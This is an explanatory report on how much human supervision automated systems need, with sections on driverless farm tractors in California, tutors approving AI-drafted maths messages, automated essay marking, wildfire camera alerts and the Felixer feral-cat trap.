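California has the best-documented dispute over whether a farm machine needs a person. Unlike federal law, its workplace safety code requires any self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, dates the first version of the rule to about 1960 and the present wording to 1977. An operator may walk beside a machine that follows a furrow, but only within 10 feet of the controls and at no more than 2 miles an hour. According to Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues, regulators mainly had in mind slow harvesters with crews working ahead or alongside.

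The Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned for an exemption in November 2018. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, asked the association for injury records and for the places where autonomous machines were in commercial use, and the association replied that no such data existed. Berg (2019), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441*, also reports that Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis, was not certain that the sensors would protect a worker who fainted or stepped out from behind a tree. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which adopts the safety rules, rejected the petition in May 2019.

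The next petitioner, Monarch Tractor, had some data. In August 2021, after 19 months of preparation, the state let it run a trial of its 40-horsepower electric tractor at two vineyards. According to *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022), the tractor gave an alert when it detected a worker within 33 feet, slowed down within 16 feet and stopped if the worker came within 7.

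Monarch petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board for a general exemption that December, while the trial was still running. It reported 590 hours of autonomous operation and 40,498 detections of people, with no injuries. By the board's hearing in June 2022, Monarch had counted 1,300 operating hours without an accident, injury or close call, according to the farm news service Agri-Pulse. The board's staff recommended an advisory committee to work out possible rules. Three of the board's seven members voted for the petition, but the board rejected it and called new rules premature until the trial had finished.

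### Why 1,300 hours were too few

Berg judged Monarch's data too small to show that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator at the controls, and statistics support him. If a machine runs for *n* hours without an accident, the highest accident rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n* per hour. For 1,300 hours, that limit is about one accident every 433 hours, or more than two a year for a tractor that works 1,000 hours a year. To show a rate below one in 100,000 hours, Monarch would have needed about 300,000 hours without an accident.

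Operating hours are also weak evidence of safety if nobody is near the tractors. When Cal/OSHA staff visited the trial in February 2022, they found the test field cleared of workers, although the purpose was to see whether the tractor would avoid them. The 40,498 detections are more informative than the hours because they show that people did come near the tractors at other times, but the log omits anyone the tractors failed to detect.

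According to Agri-Pulse, John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested to California's advisory committee in 2025 that manufacturers should record what a machine encountered and how it responded, as well as how long it ran without incident. A supervisor on board during testing could also log every intervention, which would reveal many dangerous failures before anyone was hurt.

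### What growers and labour representatives argue

Growers argue that the operator is often the person in most danger. Monarch's petition attributed about a third of farm deaths to tractor accidents, and a driver who is not on the tractor cannot be crushed when it rolls over or breathe the pesticide it sprays. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau told the board that taking the operator off the machine eliminates the hazard. He also told Agri-Pulse that the ban was absurd because it covered only farming, while similar machines already worked without riders in parks and on roadsides. Larry Jacobs, an organic vegetable grower, said that autonomous tractors had reduced back-breaking work on his farms, where he struggles to keep employees.

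Growers also complain that the rule prevents them from collecting the evidence needed to change it. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the advisory committee, told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that unions wanted data from California workplaces that nobody could legally collect there. This is somewhat overstated, since a company can apply for an experimental exemption, as Monarch did. But Monarch's exemption took 19 months to arrange, which is a long time for a young company, and the trial was small for the regulator's purposes because it covered only two sites.

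Labour representatives are more concerned about workers on foot, who walk beside tractors when harvesting lettuce or broccoli and laying irrigation pipe. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, a farmworker advocacy group, told the board in 2024 that dust, mud or branches could block or damage sensors, with fatal results. According to Agri-Pulse, her group also shared Berg's concern, raised at the same meeting, that robots could set the pace of work and push people to work faster, causing more heat illness and strain injuries, which collision counts would not include.

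They also distrust the existing safety record. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation objected that it consisted of the industry's own reports. Board members with union or public health backgrounds pointed out that neither of Monarch's trial farms had union representation, and that workers who could lose their jobs might not report a close call. Even a much longer trial would not resolve this objection unless workers could report incidents independently.

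The two sides largely have different kinds of field in mind. The growers' argument is very strong where the driver is the only person present, because removing the driver removes nearly all the danger. Where a crew is working on foot, safety depends on whether the machine detects people at least as reliably as a driver does, and nobody yet has the data to show this. Vougioukas, whose doubts had counted against the 2019 petition, argued in 2022 for wider trials because some kinds of accident would appear only after many machines had worked for a long time in varied conditions.

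### The change of position in 2024

Cal/OSHA adopted much the same distinction in August 2024, when it dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles. In a memorandum, it confirmed that driverless machines may work where no employees are present, because such a field is not a workplace under its jurisdiction. For fields with workers, the agency's chief, Debra Lee, proposed starting with machines under 500 pounds and 20 horsepower that move no faster than 2 miles an hour. The board's chair, Joseph Alioto, objected that this would cover very few vehicles. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* gives the speed of commercial models as 8 to 12 miles an hour.

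In November 2024 the board ordered an advisory committee without those limits. The committee met three times in 2025, with growers, manufacturers, unions and engineers taking part. Staff found almost no injury data from California or abroad, because accident records do not separate autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. The staff gave the board four options: allow only small, slow machines near people; require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing; approve each machine before it goes on sale; or make no new rule.

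The Mendocino Voice reported that, by August 31, 2026, the board had not given formal notice of any rulemaking. The board had chosen to wait for Monarch's trial, but Monarch had laid off its workforce in November 2025.

### What a controlled site changes

Mining companies have run driverless trucks in open pits since 2008, and one person often supervises several remotely. Western Australia's code of practice for these mines calls for manual control in an emergency but does not require a supervisor on site. It recommends keeping autonomous vehicles apart from people and from vehicles with drivers. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues see a close parallel with farming, since the trucks follow set routes on private land and face weather and falling rocks. The main difference is that mine owners have the legal power to decide who enters, whereas a farmer may find a walker or a stray animal in the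 field.

Milking robots work in an even more controlled setting. They stay in one place, the cows come to them, and they can send the farmer a phone alert when something goes wrong. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues report that around 30% of dairy farms in Iceland and Sweden used them, compared with 7% in Britain and 3% in the United States. No further dangers to workers had emerged in almost 30 years of use. Regulators could treat milking robots like any other stationary industrial robot, but they had no ready-made rules for driverless tractors.

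On a controlled site, barriers and entry rules greatly reduce the need to watch for people in the machine's path, which is the supervisor's most urgent job. They also reduce the number of stops for unexpected objects, which lengthens neglect time (how long a machine can work without attention) and lets one person watch more machines. The American equipment makers' association cites the mining trucks' nine million miles as evidence for driverless tractors, but those miles are little evidence of how a machine behaves among a harvest crew.

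Physical barriers are expensive on a farm because it has many fields. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues estimated the cost of deer fencing at about £9,070 for a 4-hectare field and £136,050 for the 66-hectare farm, which would more than triple the farm's total investment in autonomous crop production. Controlling when people are in the fields would probably cost less. Growers already clear workers from the orchards where GUSS sprayers operate because of the chemicals. At Bonterra, an organic vineyard in northern California, six robots treat 200 acres of vines with ultraviolet light after dark. Someone in the field still controls them, but the county's agricultural commissioner considers such night work consistent with the state's allowance for empty fields.

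## Approving each output in tutoring and marking

A tutor who approves every message an AI system writes to a pupil is in the loop in the strictest sense, because the pupil receives nothing until the tutor acts. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) tested this arrangement with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Eedi runs an online maths platform that schools use in lessons, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching.

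### One message in the 2025 trial

Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and chooses 2/5 from four answers. The Eedi platform links each wrong option to a misconception, in this case adding the numerators and denominators separately. It sends LearnLM the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception, and tells it to draft a short reply that helps the pupil find the mistake without giving away the answer. A tutor then approves, edits or replaces the draft. The pupil sees the final message in a chat window that looks the same whether or not a model is involved.

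The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 17 experienced teachers as tutors. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive static hints, which are ready-made messages about each misconception, and 74 to receive tutoring. Each time a tutored pupil made a mistake, the platform randomly assigned them either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

| Share of pupils who got right | Supervised AI | Human tutor alone | Static hint |
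|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second try | 93.0% | 91.2% | 65.4% |
| Any later question on the topic | 95.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| The first question on the next topic | 66.2% | 60.7% | 56.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning, since pupils met a new problem without help. It is also where supervised AI seemed to beat the human tutors, but the 95% intervals overlap, running from 61.1% to 71.2% for supervised AI and from 55.8% to 65.4% for human tutors. The gap was 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. LearnLM Team put the probability that supervised AI was really better at 93.6%, which is encouraging for a small trial but does not rule out there being no difference.

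The advantage, if real, may come from more patient questioning. The Mr Barton Maths Podcast's *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind* suggests that human tutors short of time tended to diagnose the mistake and fix it, while the model's drafts kept prompting pupils to explain their thinking. Some tutors also said they had learned new ways of questioning from the drafts. If they used these when tutoring alone, the trial would understate the difference.

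### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged and another 2% after changing one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Most accounts of the trial quote the combined figure of 76.4%. Tutors edited or rewrote 926 drafts, including those with only one or two characters changed.

Only five of those 926 drafts contained a factual error, mostly because the model had misread a diagram, and none contained anything harmful. About 44% of the edits changed the pace of the conversation. The model would keep asking a pupil to explain an answer after the pupil had understood it and wanted to leave. Another 20% or so changed the tone, for example by greeting a pupil whom the tutor had helped before.

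Five errors in 3,617 drafts is a rate of 0.14%, but the true rate may be higher. After the trial, tutors and researchers looked for errors in the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten, so they would not have counted an error that a tutor had approved. Five would then be the number of errors that tutors caught, and the share of all errors that they caught would be unknown. If tutors missed as many as they caught, the model's error rate was about 0.28%, which would still be very low.

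At these rates, checking facts alone is an inefficient use of a teacher's time. Tutors read about 720 drafts for each factual error they corrected. If reading a draft takes ten seconds, each correction takes a qualified teacher two hours.

The value of approving each output depends on how an uncorrected error affects a pupil. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* estimates that a pupil who exchanged 50 messages with an unsupervised tutor in every maths lesson would see about 12 errors in a school year. When a teacher makes a mistake in an ordinary class, two or three puzzled pupils will usually raise their hands. A pupil alone with a chatbot has no classmates to check with, and may come to doubt the chatbot even when it is right.

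The edits to pace are harder to judge because they could have been corrections or false overrides, and nobody measured which happened more often. A tutor who lets a frustrated pupil move on may keep that pupil working. But if persistent questioning is what helped pupils with the next topic, the same edit removed some of the benefit.

### The missing comparison

The 2025 trial compared supervised AI with human tutors and with static hints. It had no arm in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show what the approving tutor added. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* nevertheless interprets the results as a sign that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". That interpretation has some support, since tutors approved three quarters of the drafts unchanged, but a tutor still checked every conversation in the trial.

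Researchers can count the factual errors in the saved drafts, but they can't tell how a pupil would have learned from the unedited versions. Once a tutor softens one message, the pupil's answer changes, and so does everything the model writes afterwards. A single bad draft might have done no harm, or it might have misdirected the next ten messages.

A much larger trial in 2026 also had no group with an unsupervised AI tutor. AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) lists four planned groups: static content, a human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, and a supervised AI tutor with information about the pupil's past work. Eedi's *Launched* confirms that a person reviewed every message in both AI groups. Each pupil stayed in one group throughout, which fixed a weakness of the first trial, where the same pupil could have a human tutor one day and the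 model the next.

The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 pupils in ten schools. After a mistake, pupils who had any kind of tutoring got a similar follow-up question right 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 43% for those with static content. Supervised AI and human tutors had about equal results. Information about past work made little difference, probably because the model already had information on the misconception behind each wrong answer.

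After ten weeks, however, pupils with either kind of tutoring scored no higher on Star Maths, a standardised test, than pupils with static content. Pupils with human tutors scored slightly lower than the rest, perhaps because they had covered less material in more depth. Only 916 pupils took the test both before and after, and the trial's planners had calculated a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI groups. The trial could therefore have missed a small benefit, though probably not a large one.

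These results don't overturn the 5.5-point advantage from 2025, because that advantage was measured on the next question, while the 56% to 58% figures are for questions on the same topic. But they make it harder to treat success on the next question as a sign of lasting progress in maths.

### What approval costs

Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that keeping expert tutors to monitor the AI is expensive and "not a scalable solution". *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) puts the market rate for a human tutor at $75 an hour, while the cheapest model it tested cost under 7 cents a session. If one tutor at that rate could supervise five chats at once, supervision would cost $15 per pupil per hour, more than 200 times the model's cost per session.

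It is uncertain how many chats a tutor can supervise at once. In the 2025 trial, 14 of the 17 tutors named supporting several pupils at once as the model's most useful feature. But tutors switched between supervising and tutoring within the same lesson, so the LearnLM Team could not measure how much time they saved. The number is also limited by how long pupils will wait, since a 13-year-old in a maths lesson will not wait ten minutes for a tutor the way a field robot can wait for its supervisor.

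In September 2026, Eedi began a trial in which an AI tutor writes to pupils without a human tutor approving each message. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes the design, which covers about 15,000 pupils in 28 schools. The AI tutor opens a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when the pupil asks for one. Groot describes the human role slightly differently, as stepping in when a conversation goes wrong. The comparison year groups continue with ordinary lessons, so the trial will show whether the whole package works, but still not what a tutor's approval would add. Adding a group whose messages a tutor approves would answer that question.

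### Tutoring without approval

In other trials, AI tutors taught without anyone approving their messages. *StudentBench* compared 13 AI tutors with expert human tutors and with no tutoring, using questions in the style of the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. Its 2,383 participants took a test, spent an hour with their tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than no tutoring and 0.6 points less than human tutoring. The 90% interval for the difference from human tutoring ran from 2.2 points worse to 1.0 better, within the margin of about 4 points that the researchers treated as equivalent. They could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone.

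Supervised AI matched human tutors on Eedi and unsupervised AI matched them in *StudentBench*, but this does not show that supervision adds nothing, because the two trials used different models, subjects and tests. Most of the students in *StudentBench* were aged 18 to 23, and the researchers excluded sessions with low effort or frequent switching between browser tabs. These exclusions would have tended to remove students who were losing patience, and Eedi's tutors spent much of their editing on such pupils. In contrast to *StudentBench*, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published in December 2026, found AI maths teaching largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

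In a Google trial in Sierra Leone, teachers supervised the class, but nobody approved the AI's replies before pupils read them. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, describes the trial, which tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini model that asks questions and seldom gives solutions. Teachers planned the lessons, set the goals and led the discussions. Pupils worked with Gemini directly, often in pairs, while the teacher walked around the room helping them and could step in if a pair looked confused.

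The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 12 schools. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the researchers randomised 48 classrooms, used Gemini in half of the weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, and analysed results for 1,423 pupils. Pupils given Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than pupils given ordinary lessons. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. The same gain would equal fewer years of progress in a country where pupils usually learn more in a year.

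Classes with Gemini also had new kinds of lesson and a teacher who had prepared for them, so the trial cannot separate the model's contribution to the gain from the teacher's. Pupils who were already stronger in maths benefited most. One possible reason is that weaker pupils are less able to tell when a reply is wrong or irrelevant. If so, human supervision would be most useful for them.

With Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford University, the human tutor runs the conversation and the software suggests three replies, which the tutor can use, edit, regenerate or ignore. In a 2024 trial with 1,000 primary school pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. With less experienced and lower-rated tutors, the gain reached 9 points. Stanford SCALE links the improvement to better teaching habits, as tutors with the tool were 10 points more likely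 to ask pupils to explain their thinking.

Those weaker tutors might be poor supervisors of the tool. If its suggestions are usually better than what they would have written, many of their overrides will make the message worse. The trial can't confirm this, because it compared tutors with and without the tool and had no group taught by the tool alone.

| Trial | Human alone | Machine alone | Both together |
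|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | No | Tutor approves each message |
| Tutor CoPilot | Yes | No | Machine advises the tutor |
| *StudentBench* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | No | Teacher leads the class |

None of these trials has all three arms. Research is growing quickly, and Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with strong causal evidence in November, up from 20 in March. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how…* announces trials in England for 2027 that will compare guided AI, standard AI and ordinary study, but these will also lack a group in which a tutor approves the AI's messages.

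### When correct help does harm

An AI tutor that solves a problem correctly can still hold a pupil back, because the pupil may get the answer without learning anything. Eedi cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with an unrestricted AI tutor did better while they had it, but significantly worse on a later test than students who had never used AI.

A larger trial found harm over a whole course. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses an experiment with 2,379 undergraduates at an American public university. Access to an AI tutor built into the course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. The researchers think the tutor may have replaced other ways of studying. If so, a supervisor who read every message from the tutor might have found nothing wrong, because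 the harm came from the loss of that other studying.

Other experiments found no harm, and some found clear benefits. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto for about 35 minutes. Those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions but did about as well as the others on an unaided exam. In a trial with 95 undergraduates, an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.86 standard deviations when students had a structured way of questioning it, but by only 0.09 when they did not. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that, across the field, pupils do better while they have AI, the effects on later unaided work are mixed, and tools that withhold direct answers look more promising.

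An approving tutor could enforce the same restriction by rejecting any draft that gives too much away, but a designer can build it in once for every pupil. In Sierra Leone, only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution, although nobody filtered them. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, also placed the teacher's judgement at the design stage. Approval seems best suited to decisions a designer can't make in advance, such as whether a particular pupil has had enough questions for the day.

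### Marking essays

In marking, unlike tutoring, nobody is waiting for an immediate reply, so people can check some of the machine's work later. In automated essay marking, engineers train a program on essays that people have already marked. The program gives each new essay a score and a confidence estimate for that score. Essays with low-confidence scores go to human markers, usually along with a random sample of the others.

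The Texas Education Agency introduced such a system for its state tests in the 2023–24 school year and planned for people to re-mark about a quarter of the written answers. The program sent human markers the answers it scored with low confidence and those with unfamiliar language, such as slang.

When a program marks essays, having people re-mark a well-chosen quarter of them can leave fewer errors than having people re-mark them all. Suppose the program gives the wrong mark to 800 of 10,000 essays. It flags 2,500 essays as uncertain, including 500 of the 800 it marked wrongly. Human markers correct 80% of the wrong marks they see and change 5% of the right ones to wrong ones. Re-marking every essay would then leave 620 wrong marks, while re-marking only the flagged essays would leave 500.

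| Per 10,000 essays | No re-marking | Flagged quarter only | Every essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks corrected | 0 | 400 | 640 |
| Right marks spoiled | 0 | 100 | 460 |
| Wrong marks at the end | 800 | 500 | 620 |

Only 4% of the essays the program was confident about had wrong marks, which is too few for these markers to improve on. But the flag leaves 300 wrong marks that no person will look at. Flagging works only if the program's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and a software fault can make the program confident in wrong marks.

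In 2025, automated scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of the roughly 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state tests. The fault was discovered after a primary school teacher in Lowell read some pupils' essays and saw that the scores did not fit them. A random check of one essay in ten would, on average, have included about 140 of the wrongly marked essays among the 75,000 checked. Human markers often disagree with each other by a point, so 140 extra disagreements would be easy to miss. Unlike a random checker, the teacher knew how those children usually wrote, which made the errors easier to notice.

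Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules. This rules out full automation but leaves open how a human marker and a program should share the work. The order in which they mark matters. A marker who sees that the program has given an essay 14 out of 20 may give it a mark close to 14, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment moved towards the machine's estimates without becoming more accurate. If the marker scores the essay before seeing the program's mark, the exam board gets two independent judgements and can send large disagreements to a senior examiner. The board can also measure the program's own accuracy, which it can't do using marks from people who have already seen the program's score.

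Written feedback is harder to check than a mark, because each comment can contain a different error. No More Marking, which assesses pupils' writing, wanted a language model to set questions about specific faults in each pupil's text but could not make it reliable enough. It now uses the model for more general advice on content, where mistakes are less likely. For grammar and punctuation, pupils get ready-made multiple-choice questions based on their overall score, and teachers record spoken comments that the software transcribes.

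## Confirming alarms and licensing machines in wildfire detection and pest control

Unlike a tutor who approves every message a machine writes, people monitoring wildfire cameras can't check every picture because there are far too many. They look only at those in which software has found possible smoke, then decide whether to send fire engines, so each alarm has a human in the loop. The Felixer, an Australian device that poisons feral cats, is fully automated once armed. People test it at each site, but they don't approve each poisoning.

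### From a camera image to a fire engine

The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,200 cameras, in partnership with the state's firefighting agency, CAL FIRE. Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* (2025) describes how each camera turns full circle every two minutes, taking 12 photographs that software searches for smoke. When the software detects possible smoke, it alerts a CAL FIRE command centre. A dispatcher told KESQ that a red box marks the part of the picture that "needs a second set of eyes". She can zoom in to check whether it is smoke, and engines leave only after someone has confirmed the alert.

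At 2:33 a.m. on July 6, 2025, a camera raised an alert near Auburn, east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. Staff at the Grass Valley command centre confirmed the fire and sent engines, and the crews put it out before it spread beyond 30 feet by 30 feet. Before the software arrived, as CAL FIRE's Phillip SeLegue told the Los Angeles Times (*Can AI fight wildfires?*, 2023), staff had to watch the screens themselves, which people do badly when almost nothing happens.

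SeLegue told SecurityInfoWatch that the system alerted CAL FIRE to 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them (over 1,800) before any emergency call. But WHQR's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026) quotes him as saying that the cameras detected 915 fires that year before the public reported them, about a quarter of 3,600. The two counts may use different definitions. CAL FIRE told Government Technology that in 2024 the cameras picked up 1,668 of 7,553 fires, 636 of them before anyone called. It is clear that the cameras often detect fires before anyone calls, but not how often.

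Pano AI, a company that sells a similar service, also has a person review every alert before sending it to customers. Pineda and Peterson (2026), in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*, report a price of around $50,000 per camera per year, including a round-the-clock intelligence centre. In March 2026, Pano AI's analysts checked that an alert from an Arizona forest was not caused by cloud or dust, then notified the state forest service and the local electric utility. Firefighters contained the fire at under 7 acres.

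### Why most alarms are false

California's cameras record about 10 million images a day, according to WHQR, while 3,600 fires a year is about 10 a day. Suppose the software detects nine of those ten fires and raises one alarm for each fire it detects. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates.

| False alarms per clear image | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are fires |
|---|---|---|
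| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 47% |

In general, if a share *r* of images shows a new fire, the software detects a share *h* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *a* of the clear images, then

share of alarms that are real = r·h ÷ (r·h + (1 − r)·a)

When *r* is one in a million, *a* has to be about as small before even half the alarms are real.

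This calculation somewhat overstates the errors because it counts every image as a new chance of error. The same bank of fog may appear in fifty pictures in a row, and software can merge the repeats into one alert. Govil, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning*, merged repeats in a prototype that scanned 65 cameras in Southern California for nine days in October 2019.

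| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Images scanned | 184,160 |
| Images that scored above the alarm threshold | 1,873 |
| Alerts after merging repeats | 494 |
| Alerts that showed a real fire | 103 |

About 0.2% of the images led to a false alert, yet 79% of the alerts were false. Each camera raised about two false alarms every three days. This was a large improvement on ForestWatch, an older commercial system that CAL FIRE and some local agencies had abandoned because of its false alarms. But at the prototype's rate, a network of 1,240 cameras would raise about 830 false alarms a day. For false alarms to be no more common than fires, each camera could raise only one about every four months. ALERTCalifornia's present software is probably much better than the prototype, but CAL FIRE's published totals count fires, not false alarms.

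Tests on selected images can make a detector look more reliable than it will be in use. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (Ranadive, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial system that wrongly flagged 7.5% of clear test images. Even so, 83% of the images it flagged did contain smoke, because 29% of the test set contained smoke. Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2024), in *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection*, collected one image a minute from each camera, or 1,440 a day. At that pace, a detector with a 7.5% error rate would wrongly flag 108 images per camera every day. An operator confirms each of the commercial system's alerts before firefighters see it.

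General-purpose AI models have not removed the problem. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six of them on 224 camera frames, half of which showed smoke. The models detected 51% to 64% of the smoke and wrongly flagged 0% to 2.4% of the clear frames. Even a perfect score on about a hundred clear frames is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on the millions it must search.

### What the reviewer adds and what review costs

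Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the software's alarm threshold, but it will then miss more faint smoke. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set two detectors to find 95% of images with fire or smoke. The detectors found over 99% of images showing both, but only about 91% to 92% of those showing smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. If a reviewer discards false alarms, the operator can keep the threshold low, so review can improve detection even when the reviewer finds no fires.

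Human review usually accounts for little of the total delay. In the 2019 trial, the median time from the first visible smoke to an alert was 13.5 minutes, and Govil and colleagues estimate that a person needs only a few seconds to judge an image. They also ran their software on archived images of the 2018 Holy Fire. Smoke was visible at 1:05 p.m., and the software could detect it at 1:09. The first 911 call came at 1:17, and because telephone reports also need checking, staff took another three minutes to verify and locate the fire.

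Suppose a check takes one minute and 21% of alerts are real, as in the 2019 trial. Checking 100 alerts would prevent 79 wasted trips and delay the response to 21 fires by a minute each. Sending engines immediately would make sense only if a minute's delay did nearly four times as much harm as a wasted trip, which seems unlikely on most days. In extreme wind a minute may matter a great deal, but crews are also scarce then, and Pano AI's chief executive gives that scarcity as the reason for reviewing every alert. If 90% of alerts were real, checking 100 of them would prevent only 10 wasted trips and delay 90 responses, so the case for review would be much weaker.

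A reviewer who sees only alerts can't catch a fire that the software missed. For *Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (2010), Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues lit six test fires in an Australian forest. A trained observer in a tower saw all six. One camera system, with human operators checking its alerts, reported one fire, and another reported none. Cameras and software have improved greatly since then, but cameras still can't see through mountains or to the bottom of a canyon. In California, the main safeguard against missed fires is still people reporting them by phone.

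The reviewer may also dismiss a real fire. This should matter less if the smoke grows and triggers another alert, but some designs block repeat alerts. To avoid repeated messages about the same fire, the 2019 prototype sent no further alerts from a camera until an hour had passed without detectable smoke. If a reviewer mistook smoke for fog, that camera would send no more alerts while the fire kept smoking. A safer design would suppress repeats only after a reviewer had confirmed the fire.

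Confirming alarms can also improve the software. When the Australian capital's emergency service installed its cameras, the system flagged patches of dust and every sunrise and sunset. According to the ACT Emergency Services Agency's *Canberra’s bushfire safety enhanced by emerging technology*, false sightings fell as staff confirmed or rejected alerts and the system learned from their answers.

### How the Felixer works

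A Felixer is a solar-powered box that stands beside a fence or track where cats are likely to walk. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* how older models distinguish a cat from other animals. Four laser sensors measure the distance to whatever passes. To count as a cat, an animal must break two beams at once, at about the same distance from the box. It must be too short to break the top beam, and must not block the bottom one for longer than a walking cat's legs would. It must also move at about a cat's usual speed. Newer models add a camera with image-recognition software.

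If the animal matches, the Felixer sprays its side with a gel containing 8 milligrams of a poison called 1080. The cat licks off the gel while grooming and swallows the poison. The Felixer photographs every passing animal or object, whether or not it fires.

Nobody could approve each firing of a Felixer trap in time, so any human check has to come before the cat arrives. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes a software fault that delayed one firing by 60 milliseconds, long enough for the gel to miss the cat.

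### The photo-only trial

The Australian guidance *Feral cat management tool* requires the Felixer to run in photo-only mode for at least two weeks before anyone loads the poison. During this time it records which animals it would have sprayed. If it identifies more than 0.5% of non-target animals as targets, the operator may not arm it. Operators also need training and a permit, and must put up signs and notify the neighbours. Pets can wear Bluetooth tags that deactivate the device.

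The trial matters because accuracy depends heavily on which animals live nearby. Rickards and colleagues ran Felixers in Tasmania, where several native predators resemble cats in size and movement. They used photo-only mode, so the devices poisoned no animals. The Felixers would have fired at only one of 661 passing quolls, which are small spotted carnivores, but at 23% of 528 Tasmanian devils, an endangered species.

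A two-week trial can reveal an error rate of 23%, but it is far too short to confirm one below 0.5%. In the desert trial by Pedler and colleagues, each Felixer recorded fewer than four detections a night, including vehicles and windblown plants. At that rate, two weeks would produce about 50 detections. By the rule used for Monarch's accident-free hours, 50 error-free passes exclude only error rates above about 6%, and an operator would need about 600 to show a rate below 0.5%.

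### Thirty months in the desert

Pedler and colleagues used up to nine Felixers at a time in Sturt National Park, in the far north-west of New South Wales, from March 2021 to August 2023. The devices recorded 17,425 detections and fired 304 times, at 292 cats, one fox and 11 non-targets: nine kangaroos, one bilby (a rabbit-sized marsupial) and one tumbleweed. None of the devices fired during 273 passes by people.

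The devices had a reported specificity of 99.93%, meaning they did not fire in 99.93% of passes by non-targets. Their mistaken firings look quite different when measured against something other than non-target passes.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes by non-targets that led to a firing | 11 of 16,277 | 0.07% |
| Passes by red kangaroos that led to a firing | 8 of 1,191 | 0.7% |
| Firings aimed at non-targets | 11 of 304 | 3.6% |
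| Passes by cats that led to a firing | 292 of 1,144 | 25.5% |

About one firing in 28 was therefore a mistake. As with smoke alarms, non-targets greatly outnumber targets, so even a tiny error rate per pass makes mistakes a noticeable share of firings. The overall rate also combines species with different error rates. Over 5,500 of the detections were mice and other small rodents, which are easy to tell from a cat. In a less cautious setting, the devices fired during 2.25% of kangaroo passes, more than five times the rate in the cautious setting. That setting also raised the share of cats they fired at from just over 20% to just over 40%.

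The mistakes probably did little harm. Many native Australian animals tolerate 1080. A female kangaroo of average weight would need to swallow about ten doses for an even chance of dying, and a bilby would need one and a half. Missing a cat also does fairly little harm, because the cat may pass again. A failed firing can be worse, because it teaches the cat to keep away. After an unloaded Felixer made its firing noise at one male cat, the researchers tracked him nearby for nine months, and no Felixer photographed him again.

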